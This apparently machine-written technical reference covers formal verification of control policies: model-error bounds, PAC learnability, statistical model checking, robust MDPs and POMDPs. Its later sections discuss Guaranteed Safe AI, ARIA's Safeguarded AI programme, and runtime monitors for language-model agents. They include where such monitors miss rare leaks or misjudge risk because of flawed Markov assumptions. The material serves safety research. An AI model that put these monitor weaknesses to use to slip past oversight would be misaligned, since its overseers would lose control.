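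A learned model is rarely equally accurate everywhere, and a bound based on its worst state can be useless. A finer bound comes from replacing the model by the real environment one step at a time. Each replacement changes the failure probability by at most the model's error in the state where it happens, so the total change is at most

Σ_s n(s) · ε(s),

where ε(s) is the error in s and n(s) is the expected number of visits to s within H steps. An error of 0.1 at a doorway that the policy passes in one run out of a hundred adds only 0.001. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a discounted version, with visits counted in the model. By symmetry, one can also count them in the real environment. Either way the visits belong to one policy, and a retrained policy may spend its time where the model is poor.

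### Without a deadline, a tiny leak can decide everything

Suppose a model contains a state that the robot never leaves, but in reality the robot crashes from that state with probability 10⁻⁶ per step. The model's per-step error is only 10⁻⁶, but its probability of an eventual crash from that state is 0 when the real probability is 1.

| Steps | Time at ten decisions a second | Crash probability in the model | Real crash probability | Hε |
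|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 0 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 12 days | 0 | 0.99995 | 10 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 1 | no bound |

Making the leak smaller only delays the crash, so no bound that depends on ε alone can hold without a finite time horizon. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) gives the same example for the probability of visiting a state infinitely often, which jumps from 0 to 1 with any leak, however small.

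Chatterjee also shows that the jump happens only when the model is wrong about which transitions are possible. If two Markov chains have n states and the same possible transitions, and corresponding probabilities differ by at most a factor 1 + ρ, then the probability of any omega-regular property differs by at most

(1 + ρ)^(2n) − 1.

The same bound holds for the best policy in an MDP. For the coin-tossing robot, with three states and a 2% error, the bound is 0.126, but the crash probability changes by less than 0.003. The bound loosens quickly as the number of states grows. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.01 in a model with 1,000 states requires knowing every probability to within five parts in a million. A leak that the model leaves out has an infinite ratio, so the bound does not cover it, but Chatterjee argues that engineers often know which variables an action can change and lack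 only the probabilities.

A model built by counting transitions is more vulnerable to the error that no bound covers. If a possible crash never occurred in the data, its estimated probability is 0.

The longer a policy stays in a state where the model underestimates the risk, the more likely it is to crash. Suppose that every action in "start" might carry an extra crash probability of 10⁻⁶. "Always slow" spends an average of five steps there, so by the visit-counting bound its eventual crash probability is at most 0.000005. "Always wait" looked safest in the model because it satisfied "never crash" on every trajectory, but it stays in "start" until it crashes, so if the extra risk is real, its eventual crash probability is 1.

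### What a learner can guarantee from finitely many samples

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, formalized this fragility as a theorem about learning. They use the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion. For any ε and δ the user chooses, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples the learner needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

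They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H states of any trajectory determine whether it satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within 10 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never crash" are not.

The proof of the negative half uses two MDPs. In both, the process waits in a state g with two actions. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to the target with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p; otherwise the process stays in g. In the second, the actions swap roles. The best policy in each MDP always picks the action that can lead to the target, and reaches it almost surely. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the target in the two MDPs add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is within ε of optimal in both.

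Until the learner observes a transition out of g, the two MDPs produce identical data and it can only guess. The chance of observing none in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, and in one of the two MDPs the guess is wrong at least half the time. So δ must be at least (1 − p)^N/2, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, that comes to 2,302 samples for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. The learner does not know p, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

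Other formulas reduce to this case. If a formula is not finitary, there is an infinite sequence whose every finite prefix can be continued either to satisfy the formula or to violate it. For "never crash", one such sequence stays in "start" forever, which satisfies the formula, but a crash after any number of steps would violate it. Yang and colleagues label the states of their two MDPs with pieces of such a sequence, so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching the target.

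The bound Hε explains why finitary formulas can be learned. Estimating each transition distribution to within ε/H changes the answer by at most ε, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how small the true probabilities are. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends learnability to every computable objective, because a prefix of known length determines the objective's value to any desired accuracy. Discounted reward is one example. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after step 88 together add less than 0.001.

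The negative half holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at will, use policies with memory and compute without a time limit. It holds because a single guarantee must cover every finite MDP. An ordinary algorithm will quickly find the right policy on an MDP with p = 0.1, but it cannot distinguish that MDP from a harder one in which the decisive transition has not yet appeared.

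### Ways around the theorem

The most direct solution is to assume a known lower bound p_min on every positive transition probability. If p_min is 0.001 and the robot has tried an action 2,995 times without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the action cannot cause a crash. Under this assumption, a transition's absence from the data is evidence that it is impossible, which restores Chatterjee's condition that the model has the right transitions.

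*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different number, the recurrence time T. This is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them at least twice. By then the run's long-run behaviour is visible. The algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led straight to success, so the learner tries it. Once the transition probabilities are accurate to within ε/(|S|T), where |S| is the number of states, the best policy in the learned model is, with high probability, within 6ε of optimal in the real environment. The number of samples needed is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

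If only p_min is known, Perez and colleagues bound the recurrence time by

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the coin-tossing robot, with three states, p_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 254,000 steps, while the actual recurrence time is about seven steps. With ten states the bound exceeds 10¹⁵, so in practice an engineer would have to know T from some other source. Neither T nor p_min can be determined from the data alone, and overestimating p_min brings the leak back.

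Another option is to change the objective. Adding a deadline makes the formula finitary. Some versions of discounted logic are also learnable, but discounting changes what the formula means. A learner can instead aim only for success in the limit, as in the average-reward method of Le and colleagues, or report the accuracy ε it has reached when its time runs out. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported ε may then be 1, which guarantees nothing.

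### Estimating the failure probability from runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of satisfying the specification from sampled runs, without a model of the environment. It doesn't need a list of states, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the environment or the network.

The 2,995 failure-free runs mentioned at the start of this reference come from a short calculation. If a policy fails with probability 0.001 or more, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is at most 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. To estimate an unknown failure probability p, one can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the observed failure rate p̂ strays from p:

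P(|p̂ − p| > a) ≤ 2 exp(−2a²n).

For an accuracy of a = 0.01 and 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. This bound holds for every p, but it requires more runs than necessary when p is small. An accuracy of ±0.01 cannot confirm a limit of 0.001, and reaching ±0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

The 95% confidence applies to a single test planned in advance. A policy that fails with probability 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-run test. If an engineer tests 20 such policies and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

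Finite runs directly support only claims about a bounded number of steps. A thousand-step run without a crash is no evidence about step 1,001 without further knowledge, such as the recurrence time. If the runs come from a simulator, its model error adds to the statistical error. With a per-step model error of ε = 0.0001 and 100 steps per run, the real failure probability can differ from the estimate by a further 0.01.

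The method also needs a fixed policy. Brázdil and colleagues explain that when choices are left open, many tools choose at random or sample several policies, which gives only a lower bound on the maximum probability of reaching a bad state, while a safety proof needs an upper bound. Their algorithm produces both bounds from samples, without storing transition probabilities. It also has to detect end components statistically, by treating a region as an end component once the process has stayed in it long enough.

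### Rare events and changing conditions

Supporting a claim that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million failure-free runs, and 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion. In a simulator, two older techniques reduce the number of runs needed. Importance sampling makes failures more common and corrects for it afterwards. Suppose a crash requires three independent faults, each with probability 0.01, so its probability is 10⁻⁶. If the simulator raises each fault's probability to 0.5, one run in eight crashes. Each crash then counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a crash, so the average is still 10⁻⁶. Importance splitting saves runs that reach the first fault, restarts many copies from there, repeats this at each later stage, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of the stages.

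Both techniques need control over the simulator, and neither can correct errors in it. If the true probability of each fault is 0.02, the crash is eight times as likely as estimated, however many simulations the engineer runs. Brázdil and colleagues leave special treatment of rare events to future work.

When conditions change, past runs no longer reliably predict future ones. Suppose that all 2,995 test runs took place on dry floors, but floors are wet in a tenth of real runs, and the robot fails on wet floors with probability 0.05. Its overall failure probability is then at least 0.005, five times the tested limit. More dry runs would only raise confidence in the limit for dry floors.

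A policy can lead an agent into situations that are missing from the data used to learn its model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a high-reward shortcut. The robot's learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it and none appear in the training data.

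### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP builds the uncertainty into the model. It gives each state and action a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over next states in place of a single one. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the result as a contest between an agent policy, which picks the actions, and an environment policy, which picks the distributions. For the probability of a crash, the recursion outside the crash states becomes

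x(s) = min_a max_{p ∈ U(s, a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) · x(s′).

To check a fixed policy, one averages over the policy's action choices and still takes the maximum over p. The interval MDPs that Bacci and Parker used for neural policies are the special case in which each transition probability has its own range.

The sets can come from data. Suppose that "fast" has crashed in 1,000 of 10,000 trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, its crash probability lies between 0.086 and 0.114 with 95% confidence. The coin-tossing robot's eventual crash probability is then at most 0.5 × 0.114/0.6, or 0.095, compared with 1/12 for the point estimate. If a model has 100 estimated distributions, 99.95% confidence in each gives at least 95% confidence in all of them together.

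A robust MDP also accounts for a small crash probability that the data can't rule out. After three million trials of "wait" without a crash, each "wait" could still have a crash probability of 10⁻⁶, so the worst-case probability that "always wait" eventually crashes is 1.

Worst-case guarantees can be too pessimistic. The usual analysis lets the transition distribution vary independently for each state and action. If one unknown, such as the friction of the floor, affects every state, the worst case may combine a slippery floor in one place with a sticky one in another. A parametric MDP avoids this by making the probabilities functions of shared parameters, but it is harder to solve. In both approaches, the guarantee depends on the uncertainty set containing the true model, and a set wide enough to ensure this may allow a crash from every state.

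### Learned models with an error bound

If the policy reads camera images, nobody can write down a table of states. One alternative is to train a neural network to compress each observation into one of finitely many latent states, and to learn the transition probabilities between those states. A model checker can then verify the policy on this smaller MDP. The compression adds a second kind of error, because two situations that share a latent state may behave differently.

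Delgrange reports that recent methods learn such models with a measurable error, which makes the visit-counting bound usable. If the error averages 0.001 per step along the policy's own trajectories, then over a 50-step task the true failure probability can exceed the calculated one by at most 0.05. An error that large would use up a 0.05 limit on failure probability, so the model's total error has to be well below the limit.

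According to Delgrange, current error estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. Both assumptions fail during learning. Delgrange proposes re-estimating the error continually and marking parts of the environment that the data do not cover as uncertified. The robot could then enter the shortcut only after the verifier had certified it. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is better in all of them. It works for small tabular problems, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general state spaces.

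Delgrange also suggests that a large language model could write new world models as PRISM programs, which Storm would check against the specification before the robot used them. Checking whether a program describes the warehouse accurately would still require observations. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments on the combined system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying these ideas to AI systems in general. It defines a family of approaches with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. Model checking a policy in an MDP has the same structure. The proposal is new in its intended scope, which includes systems with a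 high degree of autonomy and general intelligence.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, names two critiques as the most substantive: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Much of the dispute concerns the world model. One commenter on the reply called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be both feasible and informative. Another asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI system does not manipulate people.

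Agustin Martinez Suñe answered the charge that advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate by pointing out that the specification can itself contain probabilities of harm. This is a good answer, and a finite deadline would help further, since small errors in the world model would then cause only small errors in the result. But the question about psychology remains unanswered, because the bound Hε is useful only if someone can establish ε, and nobody has shown how to do that for a model of human behaviour.

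Runtime monitoring is a second point of disagreement. It is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional on the world model, and a monitor tests that model by comparing its predictions with what happens. The commenter who dismissed over-approximations thought monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which is a weak objection given this condition. Monitoring can detect frequent errors, but it would detect a one-in-a-million leak before the first failure only by chance.

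The largest programme of this kind is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds with £59 million. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) added a plan for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities relative to a world model.

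The programme has since changed course. In May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools that let fleets of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. It also dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications and made cybersecurity the main demonstration area. Existing projects continue, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 supply-chain professionals to model the supply of medicines. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

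The tooling part includes work on world models. Its theory teams aim to model and soundly over-approximate a wide range of application domains. Ammann wants their modelling language to cover both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Robust MDPs also make this distinction.

ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress rather than to the critics' objection, but the objection is weaker for the problems ARIA now favours. A program's behaviour follows from the definition of its language and hardware, so a model of it can be nearly exact, whereas the probabilities in a model of a supply chain or a warehouse have to come from data.

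## Policies with memory, partial observation and several agents

Almost every method so far assumes that the policy observes the full current state, but many real policies observe only part of it. A camera does not show what is behind a door, and a language model that operates a computer receives only what its commands print. Such policies usually need memory, because earlier observations can contain information that the latest one lacks.

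A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations and, for each state s, a distribution Z(o | s) over the observations o that the policy may receive in s. The policy can use all observations and actions so far, but not the state.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork, and a hole blocks the left or the right corridor with equal probability. At every step a sensor reports which corridor is free, and each report is correct with probability 0.8. The robot would never crash if it could see the hole, but if it acts on the first report, it crashes with probability 0.2. It can lower this probability by waiting until one corridor has been reported free d more times than the other, and then entering that corridor. Swapping left and right in every report of a sequence that leads to a crash gives a sequence that leads to the free corridor and is 4ᵈ times as likely, so the crash probability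 is 1/(4ᵈ + 1).

| Required lead d | Crash probability | Memory values needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 7 |

More memory brings the probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as desired, but no policy achieves exactly 1.

### Checking a policy that has memory

A policy with finite memory has two parts: the probability π(a | m, o) of picking action a with memory value m and observation o, and a rule u(m, o, a) for the next memory value. Together with the POMDP, it induces a Markov chain over pairs of state and memory:

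P((s, m), (s′, m′)) = Σ_o Z(o | s) Σ_a π(a | m, o) · P(s, a, s′) · [m′ = u(m, o, a)],

where the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The earlier equations for reachability apply to this chain unchanged. Partial observation limits the policy but not the verifier, which has the whole model.

For example, the policy "slow three times, then fast" for the three-state robot needs four copies of "start". It crashes with probability 0.8³ × 0.1 = 0.0512, just above a limit of 0.05. A fourth slow step lowers this probability to 0.041. At the fork, the policy with d = 3 gives ten undecided pairs, since the hole has two possible positions and the memory has five values.

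### Why no algorithm can always find the best policy

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable over an unbounded horizon. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Their result also covers avoiding a set of states. As *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes, the problem is undecidable even if the policy receives no observations, in which case a deterministic policy is a fixed list of actions.

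A POMDP without observations is essentially a probabilistic finite automaton. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, writes the question with one matrix of transition probabilities per action. Given a starting distribution p and a vector f that is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, is there a list of actions for which

pᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f > λ ?

One proof Rote presents, by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, turns a computer program into such a problem. It uses a two-counter machine, which stores only two whole numbers and its program position but can simulate any program. The list of actions is a supposed record of the machine's run, with each counter value written as a row of identical symbols. The automaton has to check that each row follows correctly from the one before, but its finite memory cannot hold an arbitrarily large count.

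It can, however, compare two rows by tossing coins. For rows of i and j symbols, it tosses

- two red coins for each symbol in the first row,
- two green coins for each symbol in the second row,
- one blue and one yellow coin for each symbol in either row.

A colour that shows only heads counts as one vote, for "different" if it is red or green and for "same" if it is blue or yellow. The automaton only has to remember which colours have shown no tails. The expected number of votes is 4⁻ⁱ + 4⁻ʲ for "different" and 2 × 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾ for "same". These are equal if i = j, and otherwise the expected number for "different" is at least 1.25 times the expected number for "same".

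Further steps combine the comparisons for the whole record and amplify the bias. If the machine halts, some list of actions reaches the goal with probability above 1 − ε. If it never halts, every list reaches the goal with probability below ε. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the undecidable halting problem. Since ε can be as small as desired, no algorithm can even roughly estimate the best probability in general. Rote shows that the problem stays undecidable for one fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the starting distribution varies, so restricting the size of the model doesn't help much.

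In a finite MDP, the current state is enough to choose the best action for reaching a target. In a POMDP, the best action depends on the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. There can be infinitely many beliefs. At the fork, if one corridor leads by k reports, the belief that it is free is 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1).

Restrictions can make the problem decidable. A deadline leaves only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. Limiting the memory also helps, though the problem can remain hard. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) covers one hard case, deciding whether such policies can get arbitrarily close to certain success, as at the fork.

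The maximum crash probability of the fully observed MDP is still an upper bound for every policy, whatever its sensors and memory. The minimum may not be achievable under partial observation, since the safest policy may need to see the state. A shield that relies on the minimum could therefore let a robot enter a situation that it could escape only with better sensors.

### Recurrent networks and memories that never occur

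A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. With 32 numbers of 8 bits each, this memory can take up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) values. The induced chain is finite, so checking it is decidable, but no computer could list that many values. Listing only the reachable values may also be infeasible, since 50 reports at the fork allow 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) different histories.

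Marzari and colleagues propose defining the verification problem in terms of the policy's memory. Given the current observation o and a set of unsafe outputs, the policy violates the property if some feasible hidden state h makes the network's output f(h, o) unsafe. A hidden state is feasible if a real history of interaction could produce it. Most existing tools instead unroll the network for a fixed number of steps with small disturbances to its inputs, so they don't account for what the memory might contain after a longer run.

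The feasible set is hard to describe. Suppose a network at the fork stores two numbers, both initially 0.5. At each step it halves both and adds 0.5 to the one for the reported corridor. The numbers always add up to 1. After one step each lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so an interval verifier also includes the memory (0.75, 0.75), which no history produces. If the policy drove straight ahead whenever the sum exceeded 1.2, the verifier would report a violation that can never happen.

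A zonotope would capture this simple relationship, but a trained network's memory can contain relationships that nobody knows how to write down. Feasibility also depends on the environment, because a history that the network could process may never occur. Marzari and colleagues point out that even with a perfect feasibility test, finding all the unsafe memories would be at least as hard as the counting problem for networks without memory.

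Finite-state extraction replaces the network with a small controller that imitates it. The verifier can then build the chain over pairs of model state and controller state and calculate an exact probability for the controller. That probability holds for the network only if the two choose the same actions in every reachable situation, so the simplest way to keep the guarantee is to run the controller instead. The method may also scale poorly, since rounding each of the 32 hidden values to three levels still leaves 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵, combinations.

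### Language-model agents

The language-model policies that Gross and colleagues checked had no memory of earlier steps. An agent built on a language model normally has such memory, because each new action depends on the transcript so far. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) models such an agent as a finite-horizon MDP, in which a state is the interaction history and an action is a sequence of tokens, such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call.

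Including the history in the state makes the policy memoryless by definition. But a model checker also has to determine what the next tool call will return, which depends on files, databases and web pages that may not appear in the transcript. The state for verification therefore has to include them as well as the context. The contexts alone make the state space enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens.

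Dantas and colleagues found in their survey that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while long software tasks can take more than 100. Static checks scale better when the workflow is fixed in advance, and one tool checked graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. However, most deployed agents choose their steps as they go. Runtime monitoring can handle such agents and is the most mature approach in the survey, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. No method in the survey was sound, complete and scalable while also using a specification that captured the intended meaning and performing well on tasks.

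### Markov chains learned from an agent's runs

Only one of the survey's 38 studies used a probabilistic model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the agent's full state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts the transitions between combinations of these facts in recorded runs, then adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition so that a possible accident missing from the data does not get probability 0. PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current combination. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

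The monitor's tests used simulated household tasks, with 30 recorded runs per task. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about current agents.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it. (Dantas and colleagues at one point give the completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but that is the share of the unmonitored rate, 47.7/59.4.)

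Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. At θ = 0.3 the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. The longest warning they report, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but it has little practical value because the monitor raised a false alarm on every safe run at that setting.

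Thirty runs are also too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household models.

More runs would not fix a chain that lacks the Markov property. The property is guaranteed if any two real states that share the same facts have the same probability of moving to any given combination of facts. Suppose an agent sometimes leaves the kitchen with the stove on, and the rule allows at most five steps away. In nine absences out of ten it returns after one step, and in the tenth it stays away for ten steps, so it breaks the rule in 10% of absences. Ten such absences contain 19 steps away, nine of which lead to another step away. In a chain with a single "away" state, the estimated probability of staying away therefore approaches 9/19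 as runs are added. At that value, the probability that an absence exceeds five steps is (9/19)⁵, or 0.024, which is less than a quarter of the true figure.

An engineer can detect this by splitting the data by history. Here the agent returns 90% of the time after one step away, but never after two. Counting transitions separately for each length of absence would give the correct 10%, but it would require more states and leave less data for each. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results and note that their statistical bounds do not cover a poor choice of facts. Warnings create another problem, because an agent that responds to them follows a different policy from the one in the recorded runs.

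### Several agents

With several agents, the state has to describe all of them at once. Five robots on a grid of 100 cells have 100⁵, or ten billion, joint positions, before counting any memory. If every agent's policy is fixed and known, the system is again a Markov chain, but a very large one.

If some agents' policies are unknown, the model becomes a stochastic game. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer use, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Some players form a team, and the others act as adversaries. The lowest crash probability that the team can guarantee satisfies

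x(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) in the team's states,
x(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) in the other players' states,

with x(s) = 1 after a crash, and the correct solution is again the least one. Suppose that after the robot chooses "fast", a forklift driver decides whether to cross its path, which would raise the crash probability from 0.1 to 0.3. The game assigns "fast" a risk of 0.3. If the driver crosses only one time in ten, the real risk is 0.12.

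The game treats the team as a single player with shared information, but language-model agents usually cannot read each other's contexts. Dantas and colleagues cite a proof that what a group of agents can achieve together is undecidable when they have incomplete information and unlimited memory. Both multi-agent studies in their survey avoid the problem by merging the agents into a single automaton.

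Checking each agent separately takes much less computation than checking the team as a whole. Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a cooperative team as a violation by at least one of its agents, so a team passes if every member does. This works for rules that a single agent can break, but many failures involve a combination of actions that are each acceptable. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, and each follows the rule "enter if the doorway is empty". Each robot passes a check that it never enters an occupied doorway. If both arrive at the same moment, both find the doorway empty, enter and collide.

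The separate checks would be enough if each robot also had to follow a rule, and the two rules together prevented the collision. For example, if crossing takes one step, one robot could be allowed to enter only on even-numbered steps and the other only on odd-numbered ones. A verifier can check that each robot follows its rule without building the joint state space. Dantas and colleagues recommend contracts of this kind between agents, but adapting them to language models, whose outputs are hard to constrain, remains an open problem.

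Probability limits also need adjusting for a team. If five agents each fail independently with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. Giving each agent a limit of 0.01 keeps this probability within 0.05, even if the failures are not independent. These limits still don't cover a collision at the doorway, which doesn't count as a failure by either robot.
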